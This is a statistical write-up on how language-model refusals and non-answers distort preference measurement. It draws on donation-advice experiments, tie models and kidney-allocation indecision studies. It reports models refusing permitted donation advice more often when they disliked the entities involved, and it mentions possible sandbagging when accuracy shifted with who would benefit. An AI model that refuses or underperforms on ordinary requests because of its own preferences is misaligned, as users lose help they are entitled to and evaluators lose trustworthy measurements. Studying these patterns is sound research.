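| GPT | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

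Claude and Hermes both had many missing answers, but for different reasons. Hermes, which shares its base model with Llama but had different later training, hardly ever refused. More than half of its replies were malformed, and about a third reached the length limit, which no other model did more than 0.8 per cent of the time. A higher limit would probably recover many of these answers, and their absence is weak evidence of what Hermes prefers. Half of Claude's missing answers were refusals, and Claude produced about nine in ten of the refusals in the study.

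Some of Claude's malformed replies may have been refusals too. The reverse mistake occurred in Huang's study of moral dilemmas, where a rule flagged 121 replies from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as refusals. In 118 of them, the model discussed the dilemma but declined to place it on a numerical scale. Most of these replies were to two dilemmas about assisted suicide.

The question's format also mattered. Models refused most often when the researcher asked directly for an exchange rate, the format that most resembles putting a price on an outcome. In that format, 8.6 per cent of replies were refusals, compared with an average of about 2.5 per cent across all formats. Only 71.9 per cent of replies were usable, compared with 92.3 per cent when the scale was in words. Refusals can explain at most 8.6 points of this 20-point difference, so other unusable replies must account for the rest.

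A refusal rate from one format is therefore a poor guide to another, and the rate can also change between conditions of a single experiment. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated several studies of how people reason towards conclusions they already favour. In one study, the motivation given in the prompt affected every model's rate of missing answers. In another, the control condition did, and a third showed no clear pattern. If a researcher drops the missing answers, part of the difference between conditions may come from which replies remain.

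### An exchange rate of zero

A scorable answer can also amount to a refusal. On the exchange-rate question, all of Claude's scorable answers were exactly zero, as were 96 per cent of Gemini's. The table above counts these zeros as valid replies, but they leave Claude with no differences between outcomes to analyse.

Exchange rates of zero are unlikely to mean that Claude values the outcomes equally, because the exchange rate between two equally valued things is 1. Taken literally, a rate of zero means that the model would give up nothing in exchange. We would expect that answer from a model that places no value on any of the outcomes, but also from one that is unwilling to trade in them at all.

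Claude's replies in the other formats are weak evidence that it was unwilling to choose rather than indifferent. The researcher averaged each model's scores for the 15 outcomes across formats. Claude's averages correlated at 0.50 to 0.54 with those of Gemini, GLM, GPT and Kimi, but hardly at all with those of DeepSeek or Llama. If Claude were indifferent to every outcome, its scores should not have correlated with any other model's. However, with only 15 outcomes, a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, arises by chance about 6 per cent of the time, and the four models are so similar to one another that they hardly count as separate evidence.

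If Claude gave zero because it was unwilling to trade, that answer is much like an "always A" from a model that objects to the question. The researcher proposes asking for a number within fixed limits in future, but we still wouldn't know what a zero means unless the prompt also let the model say that it won't trade.

Gemini's zeros cause a different problem, because Gemini stayed in the main analysis. That analysis rescales each model's scores within a format to the same average and spread. When 96 per cent of the answers are zero, the few nonzero answers determine the entire rescaled pattern.

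### Three models missing from the headline

The main analysis needed a score in every cell, meaning every combination of model, format, outcome and repetition. Of the 3,000 cells, 158 were empty. Each model had 375 cells, so the reported percentages work out to 114 empty cells for Hermes, 39 for Claude and 5 for Llama. The researcher dropped all three models, which also discarded the 967 scores they had given, including 370 from Llama.

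The analysis then divided up the variance in the scores of the remaining five models. Two parts concern how models differ in their preferences. One part stays the same when the format changes (0.0279), and the other changes with the format (0.1963). The headline result is the second as a share of both:

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876

Question format accounts for 87.6 per cent of what distinguishes one model's preferences from another's. Noise alone doesn't explain a figure this high. In 200 simulated studies in which each model had one fixed set of preferences, the figure averaged 27.8 per cent and never exceeded 44.2. The forced choice correlated almost perfectly with the prediction of that choice (0.99) but negatively with the scale in words (−0.29). The researcher could not completely rule out having scored that scale backwards.

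These results describe GPT, Gemini, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek, which almost always answer and have similar preferences, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95. Adding Claude could raise or lower the 87.6 per cent figure. It would fall if Claude differed consistently from the other models, because the stable part of the variance would increase, and it would rise if Claude answered very differently in each format. The study's robustness checks removed each of the five models in turn, which gave figures between 78.4 and 92.5 per cent, but none of the checks added a missing model.

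Excluding Claude matters especially because Anthropic publishes welfare assessments and has committed to asking its models about their preferences before retiring them. The researcher could have kept Llama by averaging over the five repetitions or by using a method that tolerates a few missing answers. Dropping the exchange-rate format might have kept Claude, if most of its missing answers were in that format. The result would then cover four formats instead of five but include the model that refuses most.

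The welfare study is also limited because it collected its replies in 102 minutes, through one service and in one language. Two further formats produced no scores, and one of them, a test of what models do rather than what they say, was never built.

In the sense used for the worked example, answers are "not missing at random" only if the chance of a non-answer depends on the unseen choice. The researcher concludes that the missing answers fit this description because three models and two causes account for them all. But the model and the format are both recorded, so a link between them and the non-answers doesn't show that the non-answers depend on the unseen choice. Showing that refusals follow preferences requires measuring those preferences separately.

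### Measuring preferences before refusals

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), mostly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, made such a measurement in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* to find out whether five frontier models act on their preferences without being told to. They call the models A to E and disclose only that A and B come from one company and C, D and E from another. They also withhold the identities of the 72 "entities" in the study, saying only that someone could donate money to them.

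To measure preferences, Slama and colleagues asked models which of two entities had the more positive impact on the world. Each model compared all 2,556 pairs five times, in varying order. To avoid refusals, the researchers acknowledged in the prompt that such preferences can be subjective and asked for a reasonable choice anyway. They also prefilled the start of the reply with a statement of compliance and repeated any failed query up to 100 times. More than 98 per cent of these queries produced a valid choice.

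Because the models were forced to choose, Slama and colleagues checked that the answers were not arbitrary. The models also ranked 36 of the entities in a single reply, and these rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 with those derived from the paired choices. When asked to list the entities alphabetically instead, the models did so almost perfectly, and that order had almost no relation to their preferences. This rules out alphabetical order as the basis for their choices, but not other arbitrary rules, such as favouring the better-known name.

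Slama and colleagues then measured refusals in separate queries, in which a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two entities to give it to. They did not use prefilling this time, and they presented each pair three times in both orders. If a model did not name exactly one of the two entities, a program asked again, up to 100 times. They measured refusal by the number of attempts, recording 101 for queries that never succeeded.

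### How closely refusals followed preferences

All five models needed more attempts when the question involved entities they had rated lower. The correlation between an entity's preference rank and its rank by number of attempts ranged from 0.57 to 0.83.

To see how the two entities in a pair combined, Slama and colleagues fitted a regression to the 15,336 queries for each model:

attempts = β₀ + β₁L₁ + β₂L₂ + β₃L₁L₂

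L₁ and L₂ are the preference ratings of the first and second entity, rescaled so that the average is 0 and one standard deviation is 1. The table shows how many more or fewer attempts each model needs than it does for two average entities, calculated from the published coefficients. "Liked" means one standard deviation above the average, and "disliked" means one below. Each figure for a mixed pair is the average of the two orders.

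| Model | Correlation of the rankings | Both disliked | One of each | Both liked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | +1.3 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.76 | +4.0 | −0.7 | −2.7 |
| C | 0.83 | +8.9 | −2.8 | −3.3 |
| D | 0.66 | +43.3 | −8.2 | −26.9 |
| E | 0.81 | +21.0 | −6.0 | −9.1 |

The size of the effect varies widely between models. Model A needs between one and two more attempts to answer when both entities are disliked than when both are liked, while Model D needs about 70 more. The regression explains between 5 and 31 per cent of the variation in attempts, so preferences are far from the only influence on whether a model answers.

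Slama and colleagues interpret the positive β₃ as a compounding effect: two disliked entities together produce more refusals than we would expect from each separately. But the product L₁L₂ is also positive when a model likes both entities, so the same coefficient could arise if models refuse more when two entities are close in value, whether both are good or both are bad. Model A's figures are consistent with this, since it needs slightly fewer attempts for a mixed pair than for two liked entities. Dislike clearly matters too, because refusals were concentrated among the pairs that models rated lowest. Adding the distance between the two ratings to the regression would help separate the explanations.

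Repeated asking and prefilling would have hidden most of these refusals. Model D gave about 1.3 million failed replies and never answered 37 per cent of the queries. With prefilling, it gave valid answers to 93.3 per cent of queries of the same kind.

Recording 101 attempts for an unanswered query is cautious, because the model might have needed many more before answering. Slama and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the unanswered queries, and the correlations kept their direction in the four models they included. They excluded Model D, which had the steepest effect, because it had too many unanswered queries.

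### The reasons the models gave

Another language model sorted the failed replies by the reason given. For Models C, D and E, the share of refusals that called donation a personal decision was 51 to 61 per cent for the quarter of entities they rated lowest and 96 to 99 per cent for the quarter they rated highest. The share that appealed to neutrality fell from 27–30 per cent in the lowest quarter to 1–2 per cent in the highest.

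A donation is equally personal whether or not the model likes the recipient, so the stated reasons can't fully explain who gets refused. The user also called the decision subjective, which may have suggested this reason to the model. Model B cited neutrality in 87 to 94 per cent of its refusals, whatever it thought of the entities. The wording of those refusals showed hardly any trace of a preference, although the number of refusals closely followed Model B's preferences.

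### What a refusal reveals

The correlation doesn't show that dislike causes refusals. The preference question asked about impact on the world, so a low rating may be a factual judgment rather than a preference in the usual sense. A controversial entity might also get a low rating and separately trigger caution that the model learned in training. Slama and colleagues suspect that their results reflect associations from training data more than the pursuit of goals.

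For a researcher with missing answers, though, the cause of the refusals matters less than their correlation with the model's ratings. If a model refuses to recommend one entity more often than another, it probably rates that entity lower, so the refusals contain information about the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. The earlier example with 60 non-answers out of 100 had no separate measurement of this kind.

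The correlation is also evidence that the models did not choose at random when prefilling forced them to answer. Ratings based on random choices could not have predicted how often the same models refused in separate queries without prefilling.

### How dropping refusals distorts a ranking

Suppose a model's chance of refusing depends on which two entities it is comparing, but not on which of them it would have picked. The remaining answers for each pair are then a fair sample, and the share that favors each entity is right on average. A ranking can still be wrong, because some pairs contribute fewer answers than others.

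Slama and colleagues calculate their Elo ratings in one step, from equal starting points:

rating = 1,500 + 32 × (wins − expected wins)

All entities start equal, so each is expected to win half of its valid comparisons. In an invented example, a model likes entities P and Q, dislikes R and S, and compares every pair ten times. R beats S 8–2 and beats P and Q once each, while S never beats P or Q.

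| | R: wins | R: rating | S: wins | S: rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons answered | 10 of 30 | 1,340 | 2 of 30 | 1,084 | 256 |
| R against S refused and dropped | 2 of 20 | 1,244 | 0 of 20 | 1,180 | 64 |

The gap between R and S shrinks to a quarter of its size, although the model's preferences haven't changed. Counting each refusal as a tie (half-win coding) would give exactly the same ratings as dropping it, because in this formula a tie adds half a win and half an expected win, which cancel out.

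A Thurstonian model doesn't have this fault, since it accounts for which pairs have answers. But with no direct comparisons, it would have to estimate the gap between R and S from two wins against none. The formula's fault barely affects the ratings Slama and colleagues published, because few of their preference queries failed. Using the formula on unforced answers would compress the bottom of the ranking, where these models refused most.

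The bias would be worse if refusals also depended on the choice itself, for example if a model refused rather than recommend an entity it disliked. The number of attempts can't reveal this, because a refusal doesn't show what the model would have picked. Slama and colleagues could look for it in their existing data by comparing, for each pair, the answers models gave with prefilling to those they eventually gave without it.

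A common check on dropped answers could miss the bias from refusals that are not random. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, excludes refusals and reports their number for each model and condition. As a check, it repeats the analysis with each missing answer replaced by the most common answer to that question. In the worked example, this would count all 60 non-answers as x and give a gap of 1.28, the largest that those replies allow. If the refusals concealed choices of y, the check would move the estimate further from the truth. Repeating the analysis with the less common answer as well, which here gives a gap of −0.52, would show the whole range.

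### Refusals that follow preferences in reverse

The relationship between a model's refusals and its preferences can change direction from one task to another. Slama and colleagues also had a simulated user ask for help with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and promise to donate the prize for a correct answer to one of the 72 entities. Models A and B never refused. Model C again needed more attempts for entities it preferred less (a correlation of 0.69 between the rankings), and Model E showed no reliable pattern. Model D refused more often when the money would go to an entity it preferred (−0.54).

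If a researcher used Model D's donation advice to estimate how its refusals depend on its preferences, and then used that estimate to correct the quiz results, the correction would therefore go in the wrong direction. The researcher would not have noticed the problem from Model D's stated reasons either, since they did not appear to vary with its preferences on this task.

In a first version of the experiment, refusals were so common, and seemed so closely related to preferences, that Slama and colleagues could not interpret the accuracy scores, so they turned to prefilling. With prefilling, two models were slightly more accurate when an entity they preferred would benefit. Model C's accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the entities it liked least to 89.5 per cent for those it liked most, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Model D again showed the opposite tendency, and Models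 A and E showed no reliable difference. Slama and colleagues note that they did not directly measure sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

They found no effect of preferences on success in longer tasks that required tools, including a set of hacking challenges, but they tested only ten entities per model on these tasks and could have missed a small effect. Success rate may also be the wrong measure. In *Value Leakage*, how long models persisted with a task that would lead to a donation depended on who would receive the money. A model that gives up early has stopped answering, so persistence may be more closely related to refusal than to accuracy.

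## Modelling indecision as a response of its own: kidney allocation and political statements

A researcher can also keep the non-answers as a third response and estimate its probability together with the utilities. Statisticians worked out how to do this for human judges more than fifty years ago by extending the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a strength s. Option x beats option y with probability s(x) / (s(x) + s(y)), so an option three times as strong as another wins three in four comparisons between them. An option's utility is the logarithm of its strength.

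### Two formulas for a tie

Rao and Kupper's version, from 1967, is about perception. Agresti (1992) mentions a typical task, in which people touch two fabrics and judge which is softer. A judge may not feel a small difference. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain, Rao and Kupper assume that she declares a tie whenever the difference she perceives is below a threshold. This gives

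P(x wins) = s(x) / (s(x) + k·s(y))

P(y wins) = s(y) / (s(y) + k·s(x))

and a tie takes up the remaining probability. The logarithm of k is the threshold. If k is 1, ties never happen and the formula is the Bradley-Terry model again.

Davidson's version, from 1970, begins with a rule about choice: however common ties are, the ratio of x's wins to y's wins should equal the ratio of their strengths. The three outcomes have probabilities in the proportions

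x wins : y wins : tie = s(x) : s(y) : δ√(s(x)·s(y))

where δ sets how common ties are. Two equally strong options tie with probability δ / (2 + δ), as Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, point out.

Both formulas can be fitted to the earlier example of 30 choices of x, 10 of y and 60 non-answers. In Davidson's, the odds for x are 30 to 10, or 3, and δ√3 must equal 60/10, so δ is about 3.46. In Rao and Kupper's, where r is the ratio of the strengths, a probability of 0.3 for x requires k = 7r/3, and 0.1 for y requires kr = 9. Together these give r² = 27/7, so r is 1.96 and k is 4.58.

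| Treatment | Odds for x over y |
|---|---|
| Drop the non-answers | 3.00 |
| Davidson | 3.00 |
| Rao-Kupper | 1.96 |
| Half-win coding | 1.50 |

The 60 non-answers imply different things under the two models. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's model as gated, with one part determining whether there is a winner and another determining which option wins. With a single pair, the non-answers affect only δ, and the direction of the preference depends only on the 40 choices.

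In the Rao-Kupper model, a single perceived difference determines both whether a choice is made and which option is chosen. When 60 per cent of perceived differences fall below the threshold, only extreme ones produce a choice, and a small advantage for x is enough to make extreme differences three times as common in its favour as in y's. The model's estimate of x's advantage is therefore smaller for the same 30 to 10 split. If non-answers became ever more common while the choices stayed at three to one, the Rao-Kupper odds would fall towards √3 (about 1.73) and the odds from half-win coding towards 1.

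Glenn and David proposed a bell-curve version of the threshold model in 1960, and its results can be compared with the earlier Thurstonian ones. With this version, the gap between x and y is 0.38, compared with 0.67 when indecisive answers are dropped and 0.25 when they are coded as half-wins. One unit of X would be worth 2.1 units of Y, instead of 3.9 or 1.7.

The counts can't show which model is right. Each model has two free numbers and the counts supply two, so both fit perfectly.

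### When every pair shares one tie parameter

With many pairs, researchers normally estimate a single δ or k for all of them, and this changes the Davidson result too. Suppose the language model also compares v with w 100 times and always answers, picking v 75 times and w 25 times, the same three-to-one split as before.

| Treatment | Odds for x over y (60 non-answers) | Odds for v over w (no non-answers) |
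|---|---|---|
| Drop the non-answers | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Half-win coding | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Davidson, one δ | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Rao-Kupper, one k | 1.5 | 4.9 |

Since δ can no longer adapt to each pair, the Davidson model accounts for the difference in non-answers by moving the utilities. It places x and y close together because they produced many non-answers, and v and w far apart because they produced none. Firth and colleagues show that this has to happen because the fitted strengths depend only on the total number of ties and on each option's wins plus half its ties, which is the score that half-win coding uses. If the researcher compares every pair equally often, Davidson's model ranks the options in the order of those scores, whatever the value of δ. That helps to explain why half-win coding and a model with a separate category gave Cattelan the same ranking of universities.

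The adjustment is right if the non-answers mean that x and y are hard to tell apart. But x and y might be lives, which the language model declines to discuss, while v and w are holidays. Its preferences could then be equally strong in both pairs, and the fit would still give odds of 1.8 for the lives and 5.4 for the holidays. The researcher can detect the problem by comparing predicted with recorded non-answers. In this example, the Davidson fit predicts about 33 non-answers for the lives and 27 for the holidays, while the recorded counts are 60 and 0.

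One remedy is to give each topic its own tie parameter δ, so that a high refusal rate on questions about lives no longer affects the estimates for holidays. If every pair has its own δ, the strengths again depend only on the choices, just as if the non-answers had been dropped. Choosing between dropping non-answers and something close to half-win coding therefore also means choosing how many pairs should share a δ.

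*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) confirms that ties become more likely in both models as the gap in strength shrinks. Real non-answers often don't follow this pattern. When Slama and colleagues asked for donation advice, refusals were most common for pairs of disliked entities. Tang and colleagues found that draws between chatbots were almost unrelated to the gap in ratings.

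Even where ties do mean closeness, the models don't always do well. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) declares a tie when two algorithms perform about equally well on a set of data. Davidson's model fitted these results significantly worse than dropping the ties or splitting them did, which the paper calls unexpected. (The comparison is not quite like for like, because only Davidson's model has to predict the ties as well as the wins.)

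Chen and colleagues got better results when they used both formulas to train language models on pairs of translations or summaries. Adding tied pairs made the standard training method perform worse but did not harm the versions with a tie formula. However, the assumption held by design because they chose as ties the pairs that automatic scores rated closest, and refusals are not selected that way.

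### Two patients and one kidney

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested whether dropping people's non-answers, or splitting them between the two options, predicts the results of a forced choice. They asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, describing each patient by age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. In a pilot study, 62 people could also answer "flip a coin", while another 60 had to choose a patient. Both groups saw the same 15 pairs.

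The group with the coin option gave 581 votes to the more popular patient in each pair and 74 to the other, and chose the coin 275 times. The forced group split 751 to 149. The last row of the table shows a prediction of what people would do without the coin, made by applying the Rao-Kupper formula to the pooled votes and then removing the threshold.

| Group and treatment | Share for the more popular patient (%) |
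|---|---|
| Forced choice | 83 |
| Coin option, flips dropped | 89 |
| Coin option, half-win coding | 77 |
| Coin option, Rao-Kupper prediction | 81 |

McElfresh and colleagues tested whether they could predict the result when people are forced to choose by dropping indecisive answers or by counting each as half a win for both options, and they rejected both methods (p < 0.01 for each). The threshold model comes closest, but this is a rough test because it pools 15 different questions.

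If the two groups were alike, the figures imply that about 71 per cent of the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient. That is a smaller share than among those who chose, but far more than half.

The questions varied widely around that average. On one question, 35 of the 62 people flipped the coin, yet 54 of the 60 people in the forced group chose the same patient, so almost all the flips must have replaced votes for that patient. On another question, 26 people flipped and the forced group split 38 to 22, which suggests that about two thirds of the flips replaced votes for the less popular patient. (The paper's table prints 2 flips for this question, but its totals require 26.) Both estimates are uncertain because each group had only about 60 people, but they suggest that no single rule for splitting non-answers would suit every question, even in a survey about one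 subject.

McElfresh and colleagues describe a case where a forced choice can mislead. Two patients who need a kidney are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most flipped a coin when they could. Fitting a Thurstonian model to such consistent forced answers would give a large gap in utility, even though people evidently thought one drink a week was too small a difference to decide who lives.

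A coin flip can also be a considered answer. Someone may believe that a fair lottery is the right way to allocate a kidney, or may want to avoid responsibility for the decision. Neither motive implies that the person considers the patients equally deserving.

### Five reasons for indecision

McElfresh and colleagues then turned possible reasons for indecision into formulas. Each possible response gets a score S, and the person picks the response whose score is highest after random noise. With the kind of noise they assume, the probability of response r is

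P(r) = exp(S(r)) / (exp(S(i)) + exp(S(j)) + exp(S(flip)))

where i and j are the two patients. In the next table, u is a patient's utility and t is a threshold that varies from person to person. The score for choosing j is the score for choosing i with the patients swapped.

| Reason for flipping | Score for choosing i | Score for flipping |
|---|---|---|
| The patients are too similar | u(i) − u(j) | t |
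| The patients are too different | u(i) − u(j) | 2·\|u(i) − u(j)\| − t |
| Neither patient is a good candidate | u(i) | t |
| Both patients are good candidates | u(i) | 2·min(u(i), u(j)) − t |
| The patients' features conflict | the smallest advantage of i over j on any feature | t |

The formula for similar patients is Davidson's model in another notation, with δ = exp(t) and a strength of exp(2u) for each patient. McElfresh and colleagues link indecision between similar patients to Chang's idea of parity. The link doesn't quite fit, because two options on a par can remain so after one improves slightly, whereas a large enough gap in value settles the choice between options that were merely similar.

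In all five formulas, the odds of choosing i over j depend only on the scores for i and j. With one pair of patients, the five reasons would therefore fit equally well, and dropping the flips would be consistent with all of them. They differ only in which pairs should produce the most flips, so a researcher needs many pairs to tell them apart.

The main study had 132 people with the coin option and 132 without it. Each judged 40 pairs of patients with randomly generated features. The researchers set aside 26 people who never flipped the coin. They fitted each formula to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half, alongside a standard choice model, random guessing and a small neural network. The table shows the number of people for whom each formula predicted best. The last column converts the median test score into the typical probability that the formula gave to a person's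 actual answer. Guessing among the three responses gives 33 per cent.

| Model | Best for (of 106 people) | Typical probability of the actual answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Too similar | 29 | 43 |
| Both good | 22 | 44 |
| Too different | 11 | 41 |
| Neither good | 8 | 41 |
| Conflicting features | 0 | 39 |
| Standard choice model | 5 | 41 |
| Neural network | 30 | 32 |

Random guessing was best for the one remaining person. The neural network predicted some people very well and others worse than chance, probably because it was trained on only 20 answers.

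Similarity was the best explanation for more participants than any other, but still for only about a quarter of them, and "both good" predicted slightly better for the typical person. A researcher who assumed that every non-answer marks a close comparison would therefore be wrong about many of these people. However, the differences in predictive power are small, and 20 test answers per person are too few to establish anyone's reason with confidence. The conflict formula failed, but that doesn't rule out conflict as a reason. The formula uses only the feature on which a patient does worst, and a person torn between a younger patient and one with more children might weigh those features differently.

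McElfresh and colleagues also tried to find traces of indecision in forced answers. They assume that a person who would have flipped the coin does one of two things instead. With probability q she considers the question again until she reaches a choice, and otherwise she picks at random:

P(chooses i when forced) = P(i) + P(flip) × (q × P(i) / (P(i) + P(j)) + (1 − q) / 2)

If q is 1, this gives the same share as dropping the flips, and if q is 0, it gives the same share as half-win coding. The pooled votes from the pilot study imply a q of about 0.54. (The formula printed in the paper swaps q and 1 − q. The version here follows the paper's description.)

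On the forced answers, the "too similar" and "too different" formulas predicted better than the standard choice model. The researchers take this as evidence that the two formulas represent people's decisions more accurately, but a simpler explanation is possible. Both formulas score i as u(i) − u(j) and j as the negative of that, which doubles the effect of any difference in utility. Because the researchers capped the weight of each feature at 1, the standard model may have been unable to represent preferences as firm as those in people's answers. Consistent with this, the two formulas that double differences had the same median test score (−0.47), while the two based on the quality of the patients scored about the same as the standard model (−0.55 or −0.56).

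### What reporting indecision could save

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, trace indecision to the fact that people judge by several priorities at once. In a trolley problem, someone may want to save as many people as possible and also to save her family. For each option, Flanigan and Si add up the support from all the priorities that favour it, weighted by importance. Call the totals E(x) and E(y). The person is indifferent if

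E(x) + E(y) < τ

because no priority has much to say, as when the trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If the sum is larger, she is in conflict when

|E(x) − E(y)| < κ × (E(x) + E(y))

because strong reasons on both sides nearly balance, as when she must choose between her mother and 1,000 strangers. The thresholds τ and κ set how much support and how clear an advantage she needs. Conflict in this sense behaves like incomparability, since a slight improvement to either option usually leaves the totals within the same band.

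There is some evidence that people experience this. Flanigan and Si reread interviews in which 20 people had each talked through three kidney allocation decisions. They found that 18 of the 20 people showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard.

They then simulated people choosing among candidates with five features, to see what happens when an undecided person has to answer. A learning program estimated how much weight the person gave to each feature, on the assumption that the answers followed the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The table shows how much benefit is lost when the estimated weights lead to the wrong candidate, as a percentage of the available range, with both thresholds at 0.25.

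| What the simulated person does when undecided | Average loss (%) | Worst-case loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 0.5 | 21 |
| Follows the most important feature that settles the choice | 1.1 | 17 |
| Picks the candidate most like herself | 2.6 | 39 |

The average losses are small because most choices are easy. The weights were much less accurate, with errors between 14 and 24 per cent of the largest possible error. An exchange rate depends on such weights, so it could be badly wrong even if the fitted utilities predicted most choices well.

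Forcing answers also wasted queries. Flanigan and Si compared programs that each chose the most informative question to ask next. With both thresholds at 0.4, a program that accepted reports of indecision reduced its error (maximum 2) to below 0.05 after about 25 queries and to 0.014 after 100. A program that received forced answers still had an error of 0.16 after 100 queries, even though those answers followed its assumptions exactly. A third program, which dropped the indecisive answers, had an error of 0.34 and might never have reached the true weights, because the dropped answers were not a random sample.

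Reports of indecision help because they give a lot of information about the weights. A forced choice of x shows only that E(x) is probably larger than E(y), whereas a report of conflict, with κ at 0.4, shows that neither total is more than about 2.3 times the other. It made almost no difference whether the simulated people distinguished conflict from indifference or reported both as indecision.

Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse the extra answer to save effort, and that the gains could be smaller if the program did not select its questions. A language model that refuses because of policy would cause a more serious problem. The program would treat each refusal as proof that the reasons on both sides nearly balance, and would rule out the true weights if they don't. This error does more damage when an honest report of indecision would reveal more about the weights.

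An extra answer also can't fix a second fault in pairwise questions, which is that an answer about one case can't express a priority about a whole pattern of decisions. Flanigan and Si describe a person who cares almost entirely about sharing benefits equally between two people, but has a slight bias towards family. In any single case, equality doesn't favour either person, because the fair choice depends on who benefits in the other cases. Only the bias affects her answers, so the program learns a rule that always puts family first, which is close to the worst possible rule by her own standards. A question about two countries would have the same problem for a language model whose priority was to save people from different countries at equal rates.

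### Modelling avoidance before opinion

The tie models use one set of utilities to explain both whether a person chooses and what she chooses. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, separate the two for language models. They wrote 105 statements on economic and social issues in the United States and collected open-ended replies from six models, with 105 runs each. Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and a very small Llama 3.2, were used as released, and both are now old. The other four were versions of these two that the researchers had trained to sound liberal or conservative. Another language model sorted each reply into one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

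The method comes from educational testing, where it separates the ability of a student from the difficulty of a question. For each statement, stage one estimates

P(avoids) = exp(α(θ − β)) / (1 + exp(α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the language model's general tendency to avoid such statements. Each statement has a β, the value of θ at which a model avoids it half the time, and an α, which measures how sharply the statement separates models that avoid it from models that engage.

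Stage two uses only the replies that took a position, and a new θ that measures how far the model leans left or right. The four levels of agreement are in order, and the formula compares each level with the next:

P(level j + 1, given level j or j + 1) = exp(α(θ − β(j))) / (1 + exp(α(θ − β(j))))

Each step has its own β(j), so the distance from "strongly agree" to "agree" can differ from the distance between "agree" and "disagree". (Both formulas appear here in their standard form. The paper prints a minus sign in the denominators, which would allow negative probabilities.)

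| Model | Replies that avoid a position (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.6 |
| GPT-3.5, trained to be liberal | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5, trained to be conservative | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained to be liberal | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained to be conservative | 12.6 |

The unmodified models mostly avoided taking sides, as GPT-3.5 did when Röttger and colleagues removed the instruction forcing it to choose an answer. In stage two, both unmodified models scored between their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that such models are far less biased than earlier studies claimed.

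That may be a fair description of the replies for a user who never sees a political opinion, but it is much weaker as a claim about what the models would favour if they chose. GPT-3.5 took a position on about 8 of the 105 statements in an average run, so its stage-two score is based on a small part of the questionnaire. A little more training, on one-sided political text, also almost eliminated avoidance.

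Fitting the stages separately solves the tie models' main problem. A language model can avoid every statement about abortion without the fit treating this as evidence of a moderate view. This approach no longer assumes that non-answers mark close comparisons, but it does assume that, among statements that a language model might avoid, avoidance does not depend on which side it would have taken.

An example shows what happens if this is false. Suppose a model would take the liberal side on 70 of 100 equally informative statements and the conservative side on 30. If it avoids 63 of the 70 and 23 of the 30, seven answers remain on each side. Stage one correctly estimates that the model avoids 86 per cent of the statements, but stage two shows no lean.

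A researcher could instead fit the stages together and estimate how avoidance depends on the hidden answer. As with Hatzinger and Dittrich's formula for missing answers, the replies alone aren't enough to estimate this reliably. The researcher also needs a way to change whether a model answers without changing what it would say. Prefilling the start of the reply might work, but rewording the question is a poor choice because Himmelreich's new wordings of the trolley problem changed GPT-4o's answers as well as its refusals.
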